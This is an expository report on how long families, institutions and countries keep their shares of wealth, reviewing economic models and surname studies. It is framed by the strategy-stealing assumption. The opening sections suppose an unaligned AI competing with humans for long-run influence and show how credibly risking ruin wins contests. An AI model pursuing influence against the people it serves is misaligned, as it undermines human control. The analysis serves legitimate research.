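# How long shares of wealth and power last: the historical evidence

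## What it means for a share of wealth or influence to be preserved

Some families, churches and countries have stayed rich for centuries, while others have lost almost everything within a generation or two. Economists and historians trace these histories through surnames, tax returns, lists of the very rich, the accounts of old institutions, and probate, the official valuation of a dead person's estate. Much of their work is about how far a child's prospects depend on the parents, or why inequality rises and falls. This report addresses the narrower question of how long holders keep their shares, especially when a new technology creates new fortunes. A holder's share is its wealth, income or influence divided by the total at the same date, so it can shrink even while the holder grows richer, if the total grows faster.

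In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which humans control 99 per cent of all resources and an "unaligned" AI, one whose aims conflict with theirs, controls 1 per cent. He argued that humans could expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future if, for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size had an analogous strategy that captured about as much. This condition is the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. Influence here means flexible influence, such as money, land, political standing or anything else whose holder can decide later what to use it for.

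The condition can also apply to two groups of people. If landed families take the place of the humans and mill owners take the place of the AI, the assumption implies that the landed families could have kept their share of the nation's wealth by investing in the cotton industry.

Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he did not present it as an established fact. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in the comments that it was really a goal worth working towards. Christiano replied that he had meant something to assume for the sake of argument, and that the goal deserved its own, better name.

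### The symmetry argument

Christiano took the idea seriously because of a proof by Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Taylor considers a game in which every player chooses an action and receives a fraction of a prize, where the fractions are never negative and always add up to one. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap rewards, so no player has a built-in advantage. With 99 players on one side and one on the other, the argument runs as follows.

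1. The majority splits into 99 groups, each the size of the rival.
2. Each group independently adopts the rival's policy, including any element of chance in it.
3. By symmetry, each group now expects the same reward as the rival.
4. A hundred equal expectations that add up to one come to a hundredth each, so the majority expects 99 per cent.

In general, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least that fraction of the prize in expectation. Between those thresholds the guarantee is weaker. Commenters on *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* showed that a coalition of nearly two thirds may get no more than half. For example, suppose five players each pick red or blue, and everyone who picks the more popular colour pays one unit, which those who pick the less popular colour divide. Two allies who pick different colours always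 gain at the expense of the other three. If the payoffs are rescaled to add up to one, those three get at most 50 per cent, despite being 60 per cent of the players.

The theorem does not protect minorities. Taylor's other result describes a game in which the prize goes to whoever picks the same action as most of the players. A majority can secretly agree on one action out of a thousand, and an outsider then has one chance in a thousand of matching it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* acknowledges a similar limit. People can gain influence by working with others who share their values, and a group can copy that only if its values are just as common.

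Nearly every holder whose fortunes historians can follow, whether a noble house, a college or a banking dynasty, owned a small fraction of total wealth. These holders are in the same position as the AI in Christiano's example, and Taylor's theorem guarantees them nothing. Their record is still evidence about the broader assumption that groups of similar size have similar opportunities.

The theorem also concerns *expected* shares. Suppose a hundred families each own 1 per cent of a country and stake all of it on a fair lottery with one winner. Each family's expected share is still 1 per cent, but ninety-nine families lose everything. Shares can therefore be preserved for each holder, at roughly their original level, or only on average across all the original holders. A single ruined dynasty is evidence against the first kind of preservation but almost no evidence against the second.

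Finally, to copy its rival, the majority has to know what the rival is doing. Taylor concedes that in the real world the right action depends on one's position. The owner of a coalfield and the owner of a vineyard, for example, cannot make the same moves. They could share a method for turning whatever they have into more, but Taylor leaves open how anyone would infer that method from a rival's behaviour.

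### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

The last step of the proof works only because the rewards add up to a fixed sum. Wei Dai has objected that rewards in the world in general, and in technological races in particular, do not add up to a fixed sum, and he built a small game to show how the step then fails.

In a game between two players, A and B, either one player wins or both are ruined. Both value winning at 3 and ruin at 0. B also values a victory for A at 0, but A finds a victory for B tolerable and values it at 2. A moves first, then B, and each may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives the presser a 60 per cent chance of victory and both players a 40 per cent chance of ruin. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. If A passes, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6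 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B takes everything.

A had the same button as B and the first turn, but could not copy B's indifference to ruin. A party that can credibly risk destroying the prize has an advantage over one that cares what happens to it.

Destroying wealth does not by itself change shares, though. In another of Wei Dai's models, two players each own half of one territory and compete for a second of equal size, which they divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. Each does best by spending half of what it owns. Both end up with 0.75 of a territory, so their shares are still equal, but a quarter of the combined wealth is gone. Shares change when one side is more willing than the other to risk or waste resources.

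How much this damages the assumption depends on what holders want. Shares of wealth always add up to one, but a contest over them is constant-sum only if the contestants care about nothing but their shares. Some defenders of the assumption think this is roughly true of actors who mainly want resources in the very long run. It poorly describes most rich families in history, who also wanted to live well, keep the peace and provide for younger sons.

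### Four meanings of persistence

A finding that wealth "persists" can mean at least four things: that a holder kept its absolute fortune, its rank, an above-average position, or its share of the total. The economist Gary Fields notes in *Concepts of social mobility* (2019) that a person's real income can rise while their share of total income falls and their rank rises, falls or stays the same.

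A family can grow much richer and still lose most of its share of national wealth. Suppose it owns 1 per cent of the total, and its fortune grows by 2 per cent a year while the total grows by 3 per cent, both after inflation. After a century the family is about 7.2 (1.02¹⁰⁰) times as rich, but the total is 19.2 times as large. The family's share has fallen by more than three fifths, to 7.2/19.2 of 1 per cent, or about 0.38 per cent, and will keep halving every 71 years if these growth rates continue. The family may still be the richest in the country, if the other great fortunes have grown as slowly and no newcomer has overtaken it. If there are ten million families throughout, it is still about 38,000 times as rich as the average family, down from 100,000 times.

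Influence usually depends on a person's share of wealth rather than the absolute amount, because anyone bidding for land, votes or firms is competing against other people's money. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* argues that China's rise makes Americans richer in absolute terms, barring a conflict, but that people also care about their share of influence over the future.

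The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Fields cites research in which the United States had more mobility than western Germany when measured by changes in rank, but less when measured by how far changes in people's earnings made their longer-term earnings more equal. Deutscher and Mazumder (2023), in *Measuring Intergenerational Income Mobility*, found that a region can rank high on absolute mobility (broadly, whether children out-earn their parents) and low on relative mobility (how closely children's standing follows their parents').

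### Elasticity and regression to the mean

Most research on families reports none of the four directly. It reports an intergenerational elasticity, the percentage difference in children's wealth or income that goes with a 1 per cent difference in their parents'. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, estimate it for wealth at death with an equation that is standard in the field:

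*w*(child) = β × *w*(parent) + chance

Here *w* is the logarithm of a person's wealth relative to the average logarithm at the time, and β is the elasticity. Mazumder (2020), in *Approaches to Measuring Economic Mobility*, uses β to measure persistence and 1 − β to measure mobility.

Suppose β is 0.5 and a parent dies with 100 times the typical fortune (strictly the geometric average, since the equation is in logarithms). The child then typically has 10 times the typical fortune of the next generation, because 100 to the power 0.5 is 10. The grandchild has about 3.2 times and the great-grandchild 1.8. Similarly, the child of someone with a hundredth of the typical fortune typically has a tenth. This movement from both ends towards the middle is called regression to the mean. It does not by itself make a society more equal, because in each generation chance makes some other families rich and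 others poor, replacing those that have moved towards the middle.

Even an elasticity considered high in this literature means that the very rich lose relative position quickly. The working version of the English study, by Clark and Cummins, puts β at 0.43 to 0.50 when it links individual fathers to their children, and at about 0.75 when it follows groups of people with the same rare surnames. They attribute the gap to an inherited underlying status, which wealth at death measures only noisily. At 0.75, the family that began with 100 times the typical fortune has about 32 times after one generation and 13 times after two. It loses more than two thirds of its relative position in the first generation, some thirty years, though it remains far above average. Only an elasticity of 1 would keep the typical descendant's relative position intact.

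A family's share of wealth is its fraction of the population multiplied by the ratio of its members' average wealth to everyone's average. The share can therefore change even if that ratio stays the same, and it is unchanged if the ratio halves while the family's fraction of the population doubles. Surname studies mostly measure the ratio, and they average the logarithms of wealth, which gives little weight to the one enormous fortune that may make up most of a family's total. Converting their elasticities into shares requires assumptions about fertility and about how unequally wealth is divided among descendants.

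### Whose share

The holder may be a family, a class, an institution or a country, and results for one do not carry over to another. A landed class can keep its share while individual families within it gain or lose theirs. Unlike a family, a college does not divide its property among children. A country's share of world output depends on its population as much as on its output per head, and it can fall simply because poorer countries are catching up.

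The top share is the fraction of all wealth that the richest group, such as the top 1 per cent, holds at a given date. It can stay constant while the families in that group change, and overlooking this is the easiest mistake to make. If the top 1 per cent owned 30 per cent of a country's wealth in 1900 and own 30 per cent today, the heirs of the first group may own 30 per cent of the wealth today or only 3 per cent. Fields calls such data anonymous, in contrast to panel data, which follow the same people or families. He remarks that most of what scholars and politicians say about the top 1 per cent rests on anonymous data.

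A top group's share of wealth can rise despite heavy losses among the people who used to belong to it. Zheng (2021) reports that only 20 per cent of the Americans on the 1982 Forbes list of the 400 richest had family on the list in 2018. Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, splits the growth of a top share into three parts: the gains of those already in the group, the effect of people entering and leaving as fortunes change rank, and the effect of deaths and population growth. In the Forbes data, the second part accounts for half of the recent rise in top wealth inequality.

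### What stable shares would look like in the record

If shares of wealth were preserved on average, the heirs of any large group of people who owned 10 per cent of Britain's wealth in 1800 would together own about 10 per cent now. This would be true whether the group was a few dukes or many shopkeepers, and whether their money was in land, ships or government bonds. It would also remain true as new industries arose, because the heirs would acquire a proportionate part of the railways and, later, of the software firms. Individual families' shares would still vary widely around the average, but the gains and losses would balance.

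A systematic drift in shares would count against this hypothesis. For example, the largest fortunes might regress towards the mean in every generation, or owners of established assets might lose share whenever a new technology arrived. This loss could happen through dilution, where the new wealth goes to people who owned little before, or through displacement, where new firms take business from the firms the established owners hold. A handful of old families that are still rich would not outweigh such a drift, because judging by them while ignoring the families that vanished is survivorship bias.

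Lost shares are harder to use as evidence against the strategy-stealing assumption itself, because it concerns the strategies available to a holder, not the ones the holder chose. The family in the worked example might have earned 5 per cent a year on its wealth and spent 3 per cent. If it had spent 2 per cent, its wealth would have grown as fast as the nation's and it would still have owned 1 per cent. In that case, its share fell because of how much it chose to spend, not because it lacked opportunities. The historical record counts against the assumption only where owners tried to keep up and could not, either because the best investments were closed to them or because they did not recognise those investments in time.

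Stable shares can mislead in the same way. An elite that bars outsiders from land, office or trade may hold its share for centuries without matching anyone's strategy, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen in open competition. Confiscation is harder to classify. On one view, a government that seizes estates has interrupted the contest for wealth. But if the contest is for influence in general, the seizure is a move within it. Taylor's results do not rule out such a move, since a majority acting together can take nearly everything from a minority that cannot respond in kind.

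## Models of how shares of wealth grow, drift and shrink

Christiano has also described a deliberately naive model of how capital accumulates. This year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls the inputs controls the output. If every owner reinvests everything, total resources grow but shares stay the same, so someone who holds 1 per cent today can expect to hold 1 per cent in a thousand years. If some owners consume part of what they have, their share slowly shifts to those who do not. Eventually very patient owners hold almost everything, and shares stop changing.

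Textbook growth theory has a similar result. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) points out that if heirs inherit everything, the standard model is compatible with any distribution of wealth and has no tendency to change the one it starts with. Christiano called his own version empirically untenable, mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody owns the next generation. Other models add factors that the naive one omits, and most of these change shares of wealth.

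### Saving, spending and tax

Suppose a fortune earns a return of *r* a year, tax takes a fraction τ of that return, and the owner spends a fraction *c* of the fortune. If the owner has no other income, and total wealth grows at the same rate *g* as the economy, the fortune's share of the total changes each year by about

(1 − τ)*r* − *c* − *g*

If the return on wealth (*r*) is 5 per cent a year, the economy grows (*g*) at 2 per cent and there is no tax, an owner can spend 3 per cent of a fortune each year and keep a constant share by reinvesting the other 40 per cent of the income, which is *g*/*r*. An owner who spends 4 per cent loses about a hundredth of the share every year, even though *r* is two and a half times *g*. A 30 per cent tax on the return lowers the spending that keeps the share constant to 1.5 per cent of the fortune.

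The inequality *r* > *g*, which the economist Thomas Piketty made famous, allows owners to raise their share of wealth but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Wealth and Inheritance in the Long Run* (Piketty and Zucman, 2014) includes a model in which families plan for ever and choose how much to consume. The return on capital settles at *r* = θ + γ*g*, where *g* is the economy's growth rate, θ measures the families' impatience and γ measures their dislike of uneven consumption. This return is always above the growth rate, but the families choose to save exactly *g*/*r* of their capital income, so every fortune grows as fast as the economy and each family's share stays the same.

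If families differ in patience, their shares of wealth change. Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, cite a 1980 proof by Becker that such differences alone end with one household owning everything. But the process is slow. A group that starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, and whose fortune grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, needs about 460 years to own half, and few families have kept to one spending policy for that long.

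### Random returns

If all owners hold the same mix of assets and save at the same rate, a boom or a crash multiplies every fortune by the same number and leaves shares unchanged. Shares shift when owners use the same method on different assets, such as when each runs their own business.

Fernholz and Fernholz model this case with households that live for ever, are equally patient, earn the same wages and expect the same return. Each household has a risky investment that no other can share, so the households differ only in luck. Fernholz and Fernholz prove that the richest household's share, averaged over time, approaches 100 per cent. Another household always overtakes the leader eventually, but each period of dominance tends to be longer and more extreme than the last.

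In one simulation, a million households start out with equal wealth, and their investments return 7 per cent on average, typically varying by 20 percentage points from year to year. The households put only part of their wealth at risk, so their wealth varies by about 10 per cent a year. The richest 1 per cent hold about a third of all wealth after 300 years, as in the United States in 2001, and nearly 80 per cent after 1,000 years. Wealth concentrates much faster when the risk is higher. With half the variability, the top 1 per cent hold just under a quarter even after 1,000 years, while with double the variability they hold more than a third within a century.

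Each household's *expected* share remains one millionth throughout, because nothing distinguishes the households at the start. The median household's share shrinks, however, because random compounding lowers the growth of the median fortune by half the variance, here 0.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, the median household loses half its share in about 140 years, while a few lucky households gain enough to keep the average unchanged.

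In this model, a household that starts out far richer than the rest and keeps everything in one venture loses share on average. Luck does not depend on starting wealth, so in the very long run every household is equally likely to be the richest. To preserve its expected share, a household with a hundred times the usual fortune would have to split it among a hundred separate ventures, much as the majority in Taylor's proof splits into groups the size of its rival.

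The physicists Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, combined random returns with trade. Each person spends a fraction *J* of their wealth a year on what others produce, and receives an equal part of what everyone spends:

change in wealth = random return × wealth + *J* × (average wealth − wealth)

Concentration now stops at a limit. Wealth settles into a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people richer than some large amount *W* is proportional to *W* to the power −μ. A lower μ means that wealth is more concentrated at the top. Here μ = 1 + *J*/σ², where σ² measures how variable returns are. With σ at 10 per cent and *J* at 1 per cent a year, μ is 2, and the rich and poor change places over roughly a century. If people trade too little and with only a few partners, μ can fall below 1, and a handful of individuals then hold a sizeable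 fraction of all wealth, however large the population.

Trade holds down inequality in this model because the rich spend more than they receive. The equation implies that a large fortune's expected lead over the average shrinks by *J*, or 1 per cent a year. Fernholz and Fernholz would call this a redistributive mechanism, their term for anything that makes large fortunes grow proportionally more slowly than small ones. They show that the distribution never stabilises without such a mechanism.

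### Heirs and marriage

Inheritance can divide a fortune without moving wealth out of the family. Suppose a couple has 100 times the average fortune, in a population where every couple has two children and divides its estate equally. If the children marry people as rich as themselves, each new couple again has 100 times the average. If they and their descendants marry people of average wealth, each couple has 50.5 times the average in the first generation, 25.75 times in the second, and about 4 times in the fifth. By then there are 32 such couples, who together still hold the original fortune plus what the spouses brought. A study that followed one line of descent, such as people who share a surname, would therefore show a steep decline, while a study that found all the descendants would show no loss of share.

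Primogeniture keeps a fortune in one piece by leaving everything to the eldest son. Piketty and Zucman quote the resulting Pareto exponent as log(1 + *n*)/log(1 + *sr*), where *n* is population growth per generation and *sr* is the growth of an inherited estate over the same period. This generalises a formula by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If estates grow by 30 per cent and the population by 50 per cent, the exponent is about 1.5. If population growth slows to 40 per cent, the exponent falls to about 1.3, because fewer people without property are added for each intact estate.

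The effect of bequests on inequality depends less on their size than on whether rich families pass on a larger or smaller share of their wealth than poorer families do. Fernholz and Fernholz note that bequests equalise wealth if rich families pass on 98 per cent of their fortunes and poorer families 99 per cent, and also if rich families pass on 1 per cent and poorer families 2 per cent.

### Dilution by newcomers

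A holder can also lose share without spending, dividing or losing anything, simply because other people create new wealth. If newcomers acquire a fraction *d* of all wealth each year, and existing owners otherwise keep pace with one another, the original owners' share after *t* years is

starting share × (1 − *d*)ᵗ

A share that shrinks by 1 per cent a year halves in about 70 years and falls to 13 per cent of its starting value in 200 years. At 2 per cent a year, it halves in 34 years. Each year's newcomers are existing owners the next year, so their share then shrinks at the same rate.

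Growth does not by itself reduce existing owners' share of wealth. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and they receive all the new wealth, their share stays constant. If they only keep what they had, their share halves in 23 years. Their share falls faster when more of the new wealth goes to people who owned little before, and that portion may well rise when a new technology arrives. Displacement would reduce their share further.

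The model that Moll and colleagues built to study automation takes dilution to its extreme. People start life with no assets and consume whatever they have left just before they die. Nobody inherits, so the share of wealth held by today's owners falls to zero by the time the last of them dies. Wealth is still very unequal at every date because some people have had much longer than others to accumulate it.

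### Income from work

Wages let people who own nothing start to build wealth, while a salary adds little to a large fortune relative to its size. Stiglitz's 1969 model, which Piketty and Zucman call the first attempt to analyse the long-run distribution of wealth in the standard growth model, builds on this difference. In it, fortunes converge if everyone earns the same wage and saves by the same simple rule.

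In a version by Piketty and Zucman, a family's wealth relative to the average, *z*, changes from one generation to the next as follows, leaving luck aside:

*z*(next) = (1 − ω) + ω × *z*

The number ω is the fraction of a family's lead over the average that survives a generation. It depends on how much families pass on and on *r* − *g*. With illustrative values that include a gap of 2 per cent between *r* and *g*, ω is 0.36. A family with 100 times the average wealth would then have about 37 times the average after one generation and 14 times after two. This resembles the regression to the mean that elasticities describe, but it applies to wealth itself rather than to its logarithm.

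Convergence depends on the rich not saving a much larger part of their resources than the poor. Bourguignon (1981), in *Pareto Superiority of Unegalitarian Equilibria in Stiglitz' Model of Wealth Distribution*, showed that if the saving rate rises with income, a stable two-class society is possible as well as an equal one. Which one emerges depends on the initial distribution of wealth, and in the two-class society the class that begins rich stays rich.

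According to Zucman's lecture notes in *Globalization, Inequality and Redistribution*, once a group's share of wealth has settled, it equals the group's share of income multiplied by its saving rate relative to the average. A group that receives 20 per cent of income and saves at twice the average rate ends up with 40 per cent of the wealth.

### How the gap between *r* and *g* sets concentration

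Piketty and Zucman's best-known result combines wages, which equalise, with chance, which does the opposite. In their worked example, each generation of a family has a 10 per cent chance of caring a great deal about bequests. Otherwise it leaves nothing. The distribution of wealth settles into a Pareto shape at the top, and its concentration rises with

ω = *s* × *e*^((*r* − *g*)*H*)

where *s* is the average taste for leaving wealth, *H* is the length of a generation and *r* is the return after tax. A high return enlarges inherited fortunes, and slow growth means that wages do little to help others catch up. Because the gap compounds over thirty years, small changes matter. When *r* − *g* rises from 2 to 3 per cent, ω rises from 0.36 to 0.49.

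The paper compares this to a move from a society where the top 1 per cent own 20 to 30 per cent of wealth to one where they own 50 to 60 per cent. An exact calculation of the paper's own example gives a smaller rise, from about 43 per cent to 54 per cent.

Other economists doubt that the gap has this effect once the rest of the economy adjusts. *The Piketty Transition*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, models an economy in which slower growth leads capitalists to accumulate more, but abundant capital raises wages relative to returns. In this model, economies with no growth generally end up with a lower ratio of capitalists' income to workers' income than growing ones. Vilks (2025), in *On the Role of Luck for the Concentration of Capital*, found in simulations that random returns and inheritance could concentrate capital, but questions whether *r* > *g* does so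 by itself. Any result about a settled distribution also fits poorly with the data in *A Statistical Model of Inequality* (2016), where top shares had been rising for three decades.

In the worked example, the top 1 per cent own 43 per cent of wealth in every generation, but nine in ten of those families leave nothing to the next generation, and moderately rich families take their places. Together, the children of the original top 1 per cent can expect to hold about 16 per cent of wealth, and the grandchildren between 6 and 7 per cent. In Piketty and Zucman's other model, in which families plan for ever, the top 1 per cent could own the same 43 per cent and be the same families throughout.

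A stable top share can be a sign of turnover. Where each fortune depends on its own luck, the top share would keep rising unless something pulled large fortunes back towards the average. If the share is stable, then, those who are rich at any one time must be losing share on average. The level of the top share may be a little more informative about turnover than its stability. In *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz 2016), a stronger pull towards the average makes society both more equal and more mobile, while greater investment risk makes it less equal.

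### Competition between investment rules

In all these models luck or thrift separates the winners from the losers, but investors also differ in how well they choose investments. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how a gambler with useful information should bet to make capital grow fastest. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and bets are at even odds, staking everything on heads each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of surviving twenty tosses is about one in 27,000. Kelly's rule is to maximise the expected *logarithm* of wealth. Here that means staking 20 per cent of capital on each toss, and capital then grows by about 2 per cent a toss in the long run.

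In a financial market the odds are prices, which investors set by trading with one another. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews what happens when investors follow different rules. If one investor saves at least as much as anyone else and divides those savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities, that investor eventually owns everything, provided no one else's rule is as good. Some rational rules sacrifice growth for safety, and investors who use them can lose everything to investors who behave irrationally.

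*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example with two outcomes, A and B. Suppose that each is equally likely, that one trader knows this and that another puts A at 60 per cent. They begin with equal wealth and save at the same rate. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's falls by a sixth (0.5/0.6) when A happens and rises by a quarter (0.5/0.4) when B happens. On average the ratio grows by about 2 per cent a round and doubles every 34 rounds. A higher saving rate can make up for the error. If the mistaken trader saves 97 per cent of wealth each round and the accurate one 95 per cent, the mistaken trader's share of wealth tends to grow, though very slowly.

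In this model, a small holder who saves at the same rate and judges as well as a large one does equally well in proportion to their wealth, which is close to what the strategy-stealing assumption requires. But the model leaves out copying by design, partly on the view that traders in developed financial markets learn from one another much more slowly than they trade. Copying would stop a mistaken trader's losses without reversing them, so a trader who copied the other's beliefs after 34 rounds would typically be left with a third of the wealth instead of half.

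The result also needs complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that only patience and the accuracy of beliefs decide who survives in such markets. When some bets are unavailable, the well informed can lose. For instance, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that sensible investors prefer to consume now, and saving so little then ruins them.

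### What each model predicts

The models make different predictions about the original owners as a group and about individual families.

| Model | Original owners' heirs, taken together | Individual families |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reinvests alike in the same assets | Constant share | Constant share and rank |
| Different saving, spending or tax rates | Share drifts steadily up or down | Losses match high spending or tax; ranks change slowly |
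| Separate random returns | Constant share on average, if large owners diversify | Most lose, a few gain enormously, and the spread keeps widening |
| Equal division and marriage to outsiders | Constant share | Wealth per descendant falls, fastest in large families |
| Dilution | Share falls by the same percentage for large and small owners | New names appear among the rich, above all when new industries arise |
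| Saving from wages | Share falls if the owners began above average, and rises if below | The lead over the average shrinks by a constant fraction each generation |
| Market selection | Share moves to the patient and well informed | Losses follow bad investments and stop once the family copies better ones |

Several of these processes surely operate at once, and most of them could explain a single falling share. Records of many families over many generations can help distinguish between them. If only luck and wages mattered, the rank of a family's distant ancestors would soon stop predicting its own. Benhabib, Bisin and Fernholz (2021), in *Heterogeneous Dynasties and Long-Run Mobility*, found that a model with random returns produces a realistic distribution of wealth but cannot reproduce the correlation that other researchers have found between families' wealth ranks almost 600 years apart.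 They had to add permanent differences between families to come closer to it.

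## Surname studies of family status over centuries

The correlation across almost 600 years is based on surnames. Few family trees reach back that far, and those that do tend to belong to families that stayed prominent enough to keep records. A surname normally passes from father to child whether the family rises or sinks, so the descendants who became labourers carry it as well as those who stayed rich.

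### Why a surname can stand in for a family tree

Researchers can use surnames to track family status only if some names are associated with wealth or poverty. Common English surnames are not. Clark and Cummins explain that slow mobility had brought them to the same average status by about 1650, so the name Brown gives no clue to a person's wealth. Rare names still differ in average status, because many of their bearers are related and because one merchant's fortune can raise the average of a group of twenty people. In 1881 about 1.3 million people in England, or 5 per cent of the population, had one of some 92,000 rare surnames. Researchers can treat everyone with a rare surname, such as Bazalgette, as one large family without tracing how they are related.

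Surname studies follow only one line of descent, because daughters' children usually take another name. People can also share a name without sharing an ancestor, which weakens the measured link between generations.

### Rare names in English probate records

Clark and Cummins chose 634 surnames, each held by 40 or fewer people in 1881. They found most of the rich names in a list of people who had died between 1809 and 1839 leaving £100,000 or more, and the poor ones among long-term workhouse inmates and people charged with crimes in London and Essex. They sorted the names by the average wealth of bearers who died between 1858 and 1887, and followed them through 21,618 deaths up to 2012. Each name stayed in its original group however its bearers fared after 1887, which guards against survivorship bias.

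Most people in Victorian England left too little to need probate. For them, Clark and Cummins assumed an estate of half the minimum that required probate, or £5 in the early decades. They measured everyone's wealth against that of people called Brown, whom they used to represent the population.

About a fifth of the people in the sample could be matched to their fathers. Comparing them with their fathers gives the lower elasticity, 0.43, or 0.50 if only fathers with probated estates count. Averages for the richer surnames give the higher one, 0.74. Flaws in the surname method cannot easily explain the gap, because most of them should have lowered the surname estimate. For example, the averages include childless people, and wives who were born into other families.

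Neither figure fell over time. From one generation to the next, the elasticity for the richer surnames was 0.71, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.83, the last with a wide margin of error. Over the same period, the top rate of inheritance tax rose from at most about 4 per cent for the first generation to an average of 69 per cent for people who died between 1960 and 1993. Electricity, cars and computers also arrived. If any of these changes had moved wealth from old families to new ones unusually fast, the elasticity should have dipped, although a brief dip would be hard to see because each group spans thirty or forty years of deaths.

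### Inherited status and luck

To explain the two figures, Clark and Cummins split wealth into two parts:

wealth at death = underlying status + chance

underlying status of child = *b* × underlying status of parent + chance

All quantities are logarithms relative to the average. Parents pass on only their underlying status, and a fraction *b*, about 0.72, of any lead in that status survives to the next generation. If underlying status accounts for a fraction θ of the variation in wealth, the elasticity of wealth between parents and children is θ × *b*. If θ is 0.6, the elasticity is 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.43.

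Suppose a father dies with 100 times the typical fortune. On average, people that rich have an underlying status worth about 16 times the typical fortune, and good luck has multiplied it by 6.3. The child inherits none of the luck and has about 7 times the typical fortune (16 to the power 0.72). The grandchild has about 4 times and the great-grandchild just under 3. The family loses most of its lead in one generation and the rest much more slowly. If the multiple were instead raised to the power 0.43 in every generation, the great-grandchild would have only 1.4 times the typical fortune.

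Some people in a surname group die unusually rich for their status and others unusually poor, so luck largely cancels out of the group's average, which therefore falls at the slower rate, *b*. This works only if the researcher picks the names on earlier evidence. Picking them for their bearers' current wealth would favor groups that had good luck, which may be why the richest English names fell toward the population average fastest in the first generation, when their elasticity was 0.63.

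The model also predicts elasticities for more distant relatives. If only the parent–child figure mattered, the elasticity between grandparents and grandchildren would be 0.43 squared, or 0.18. The model predicts 0.31, and Clark and Cummins found 0.29. For great-grandparents and great-grandchildren, it predicts 0.23, and they found 0.26.

When we measure shares of wealth, we should count the chance part of a fortune as real wealth, not measurement error. A man who became rich by chance owns the money, and his heirs' share falls if they cannot repeat his luck. Anyone who starts with the richest people of a given year should therefore expect both the steep first drop and the slow decline that follows.

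### Florence in 1427 and 2011

In 1427, the government of Florence surveyed the occupations and property of about 10,000 households. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) compared this survey with the city's tax records for 2011. They had no records linking families across the two sources, so they used a two-sample method.

1. From the 1427 survey, they estimated the typical earnings and wealth that went with each surname, after allowing for age and sex.
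2. They assigned those figures to people with the same surname in 2011, and measured how far present earnings and wealth rose with them.

Slightly less than half of the 1,900 surnames reappeared among modern taxpayers, with about 52,000 bearers. The elasticity of earnings was about 0.04. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more in 2011 than descendants of a family at the 10th percentile. The gap in real wealth, here mainly land and buildings, was 12 per cent.

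Chance is unlikely to explain the link. Barone and Mocetti shuffled the surnames of modern taxpayers at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced a link as strong. Missing families are a bigger concern, because those that died out or left may have fared differently from those that stayed. Barone and Mocetti added the missing names back and assumed that their descendants had kept no advantage. The earnings elasticity fell to 0.016 but remained positive.

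An elasticity of 0.04 over about 20 generations implies an average of roughly 0.85 per generation, because 0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.04. An elasticity of 0.5 per generation, close to modern estimates for Italy, would produce an elasticity of about one millionth over the same period. The per-generation average is not sensitive to the exact long-run figure, since even 0.016 implies 0.81.

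Barone and Mocetti calculate that persistence of slightly more than 0.9 per generation until the nineteenth century, followed by a decline to 0.5 during the twentieth, would produce the same result as a constant 0.85. They have some evidence for such a decline. Using a method that Maia Güell and colleagues developed, they found that surnames explained much more of the variation in incomes in 1427 than in 2005, although the two sets of records are hard to compare. If grandparents also influence their grandchildren directly, persistence of about 0.6 before the twentieth century would have been enough to produce this result.

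The figure of 0.85 can make it seem that the old families kept more of their advantage than they did. At an elasticity of 0.04, if a surname's bearers earned 100 times the typical amount in 1427, its bearers today would earn only 20 per cent more than the typical amount. Barone and Mocetti's elasticity for real wealth is lower, between 0.02 and 0.03, so a hundredfold lead in property would have shrunk to between 10 and 15 per cent. Their 12 per cent gap in wealth is larger than the 5 per cent gap in earnings because wealth was far more unequal than earnings to begin with.

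### Clark's law of mobility

In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), Gregory Clark applied surname methods to countries as different as Sweden, India, China, Japan and Chile. He concluded that status persists at a rate of 0.7 to 0.8 almost everywhere, whatever the institutions. Torche and Corvalan (2016), in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data*, quote his claim that Sweden's welfare state, including its free universities, did nothing to raise mobility. Clark also likened the inheritance of status to that of genes, but said this did not prove that genes transmit status.

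If Clark's explanation is right, averaging over any large group should remove the luck and give a figure of 0.7 or more. Solon (2018) collected tests of this prediction in *What Do We Know So Far About Multigenerational Mobility?*, and the prediction failed most of them. Studies that grouped Americans by their immigrant ancestors' country of origin, or by state of birth, found about 0.45. Raj Chetty and colleagues used American income tax records and found 0.42 across all surnames and about 0.35 across rare ones. They found 0.81 only for the seven most common surnames, and suspected that those names were a proxy for race.

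Clark and Cummins also predicted that combining several measures of status would bring ordinary parent–child estimates much closer to the surname figure. Kelly Vosters tested this on American families by adding parents' education and occupation to their income. Solon reports that the elasticity rose only from 0.44 to 0.47. In Sweden, Vosters and Martin Nybom found that their estimate rose from 0.23 to just under 0.30.

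### The grouping objection

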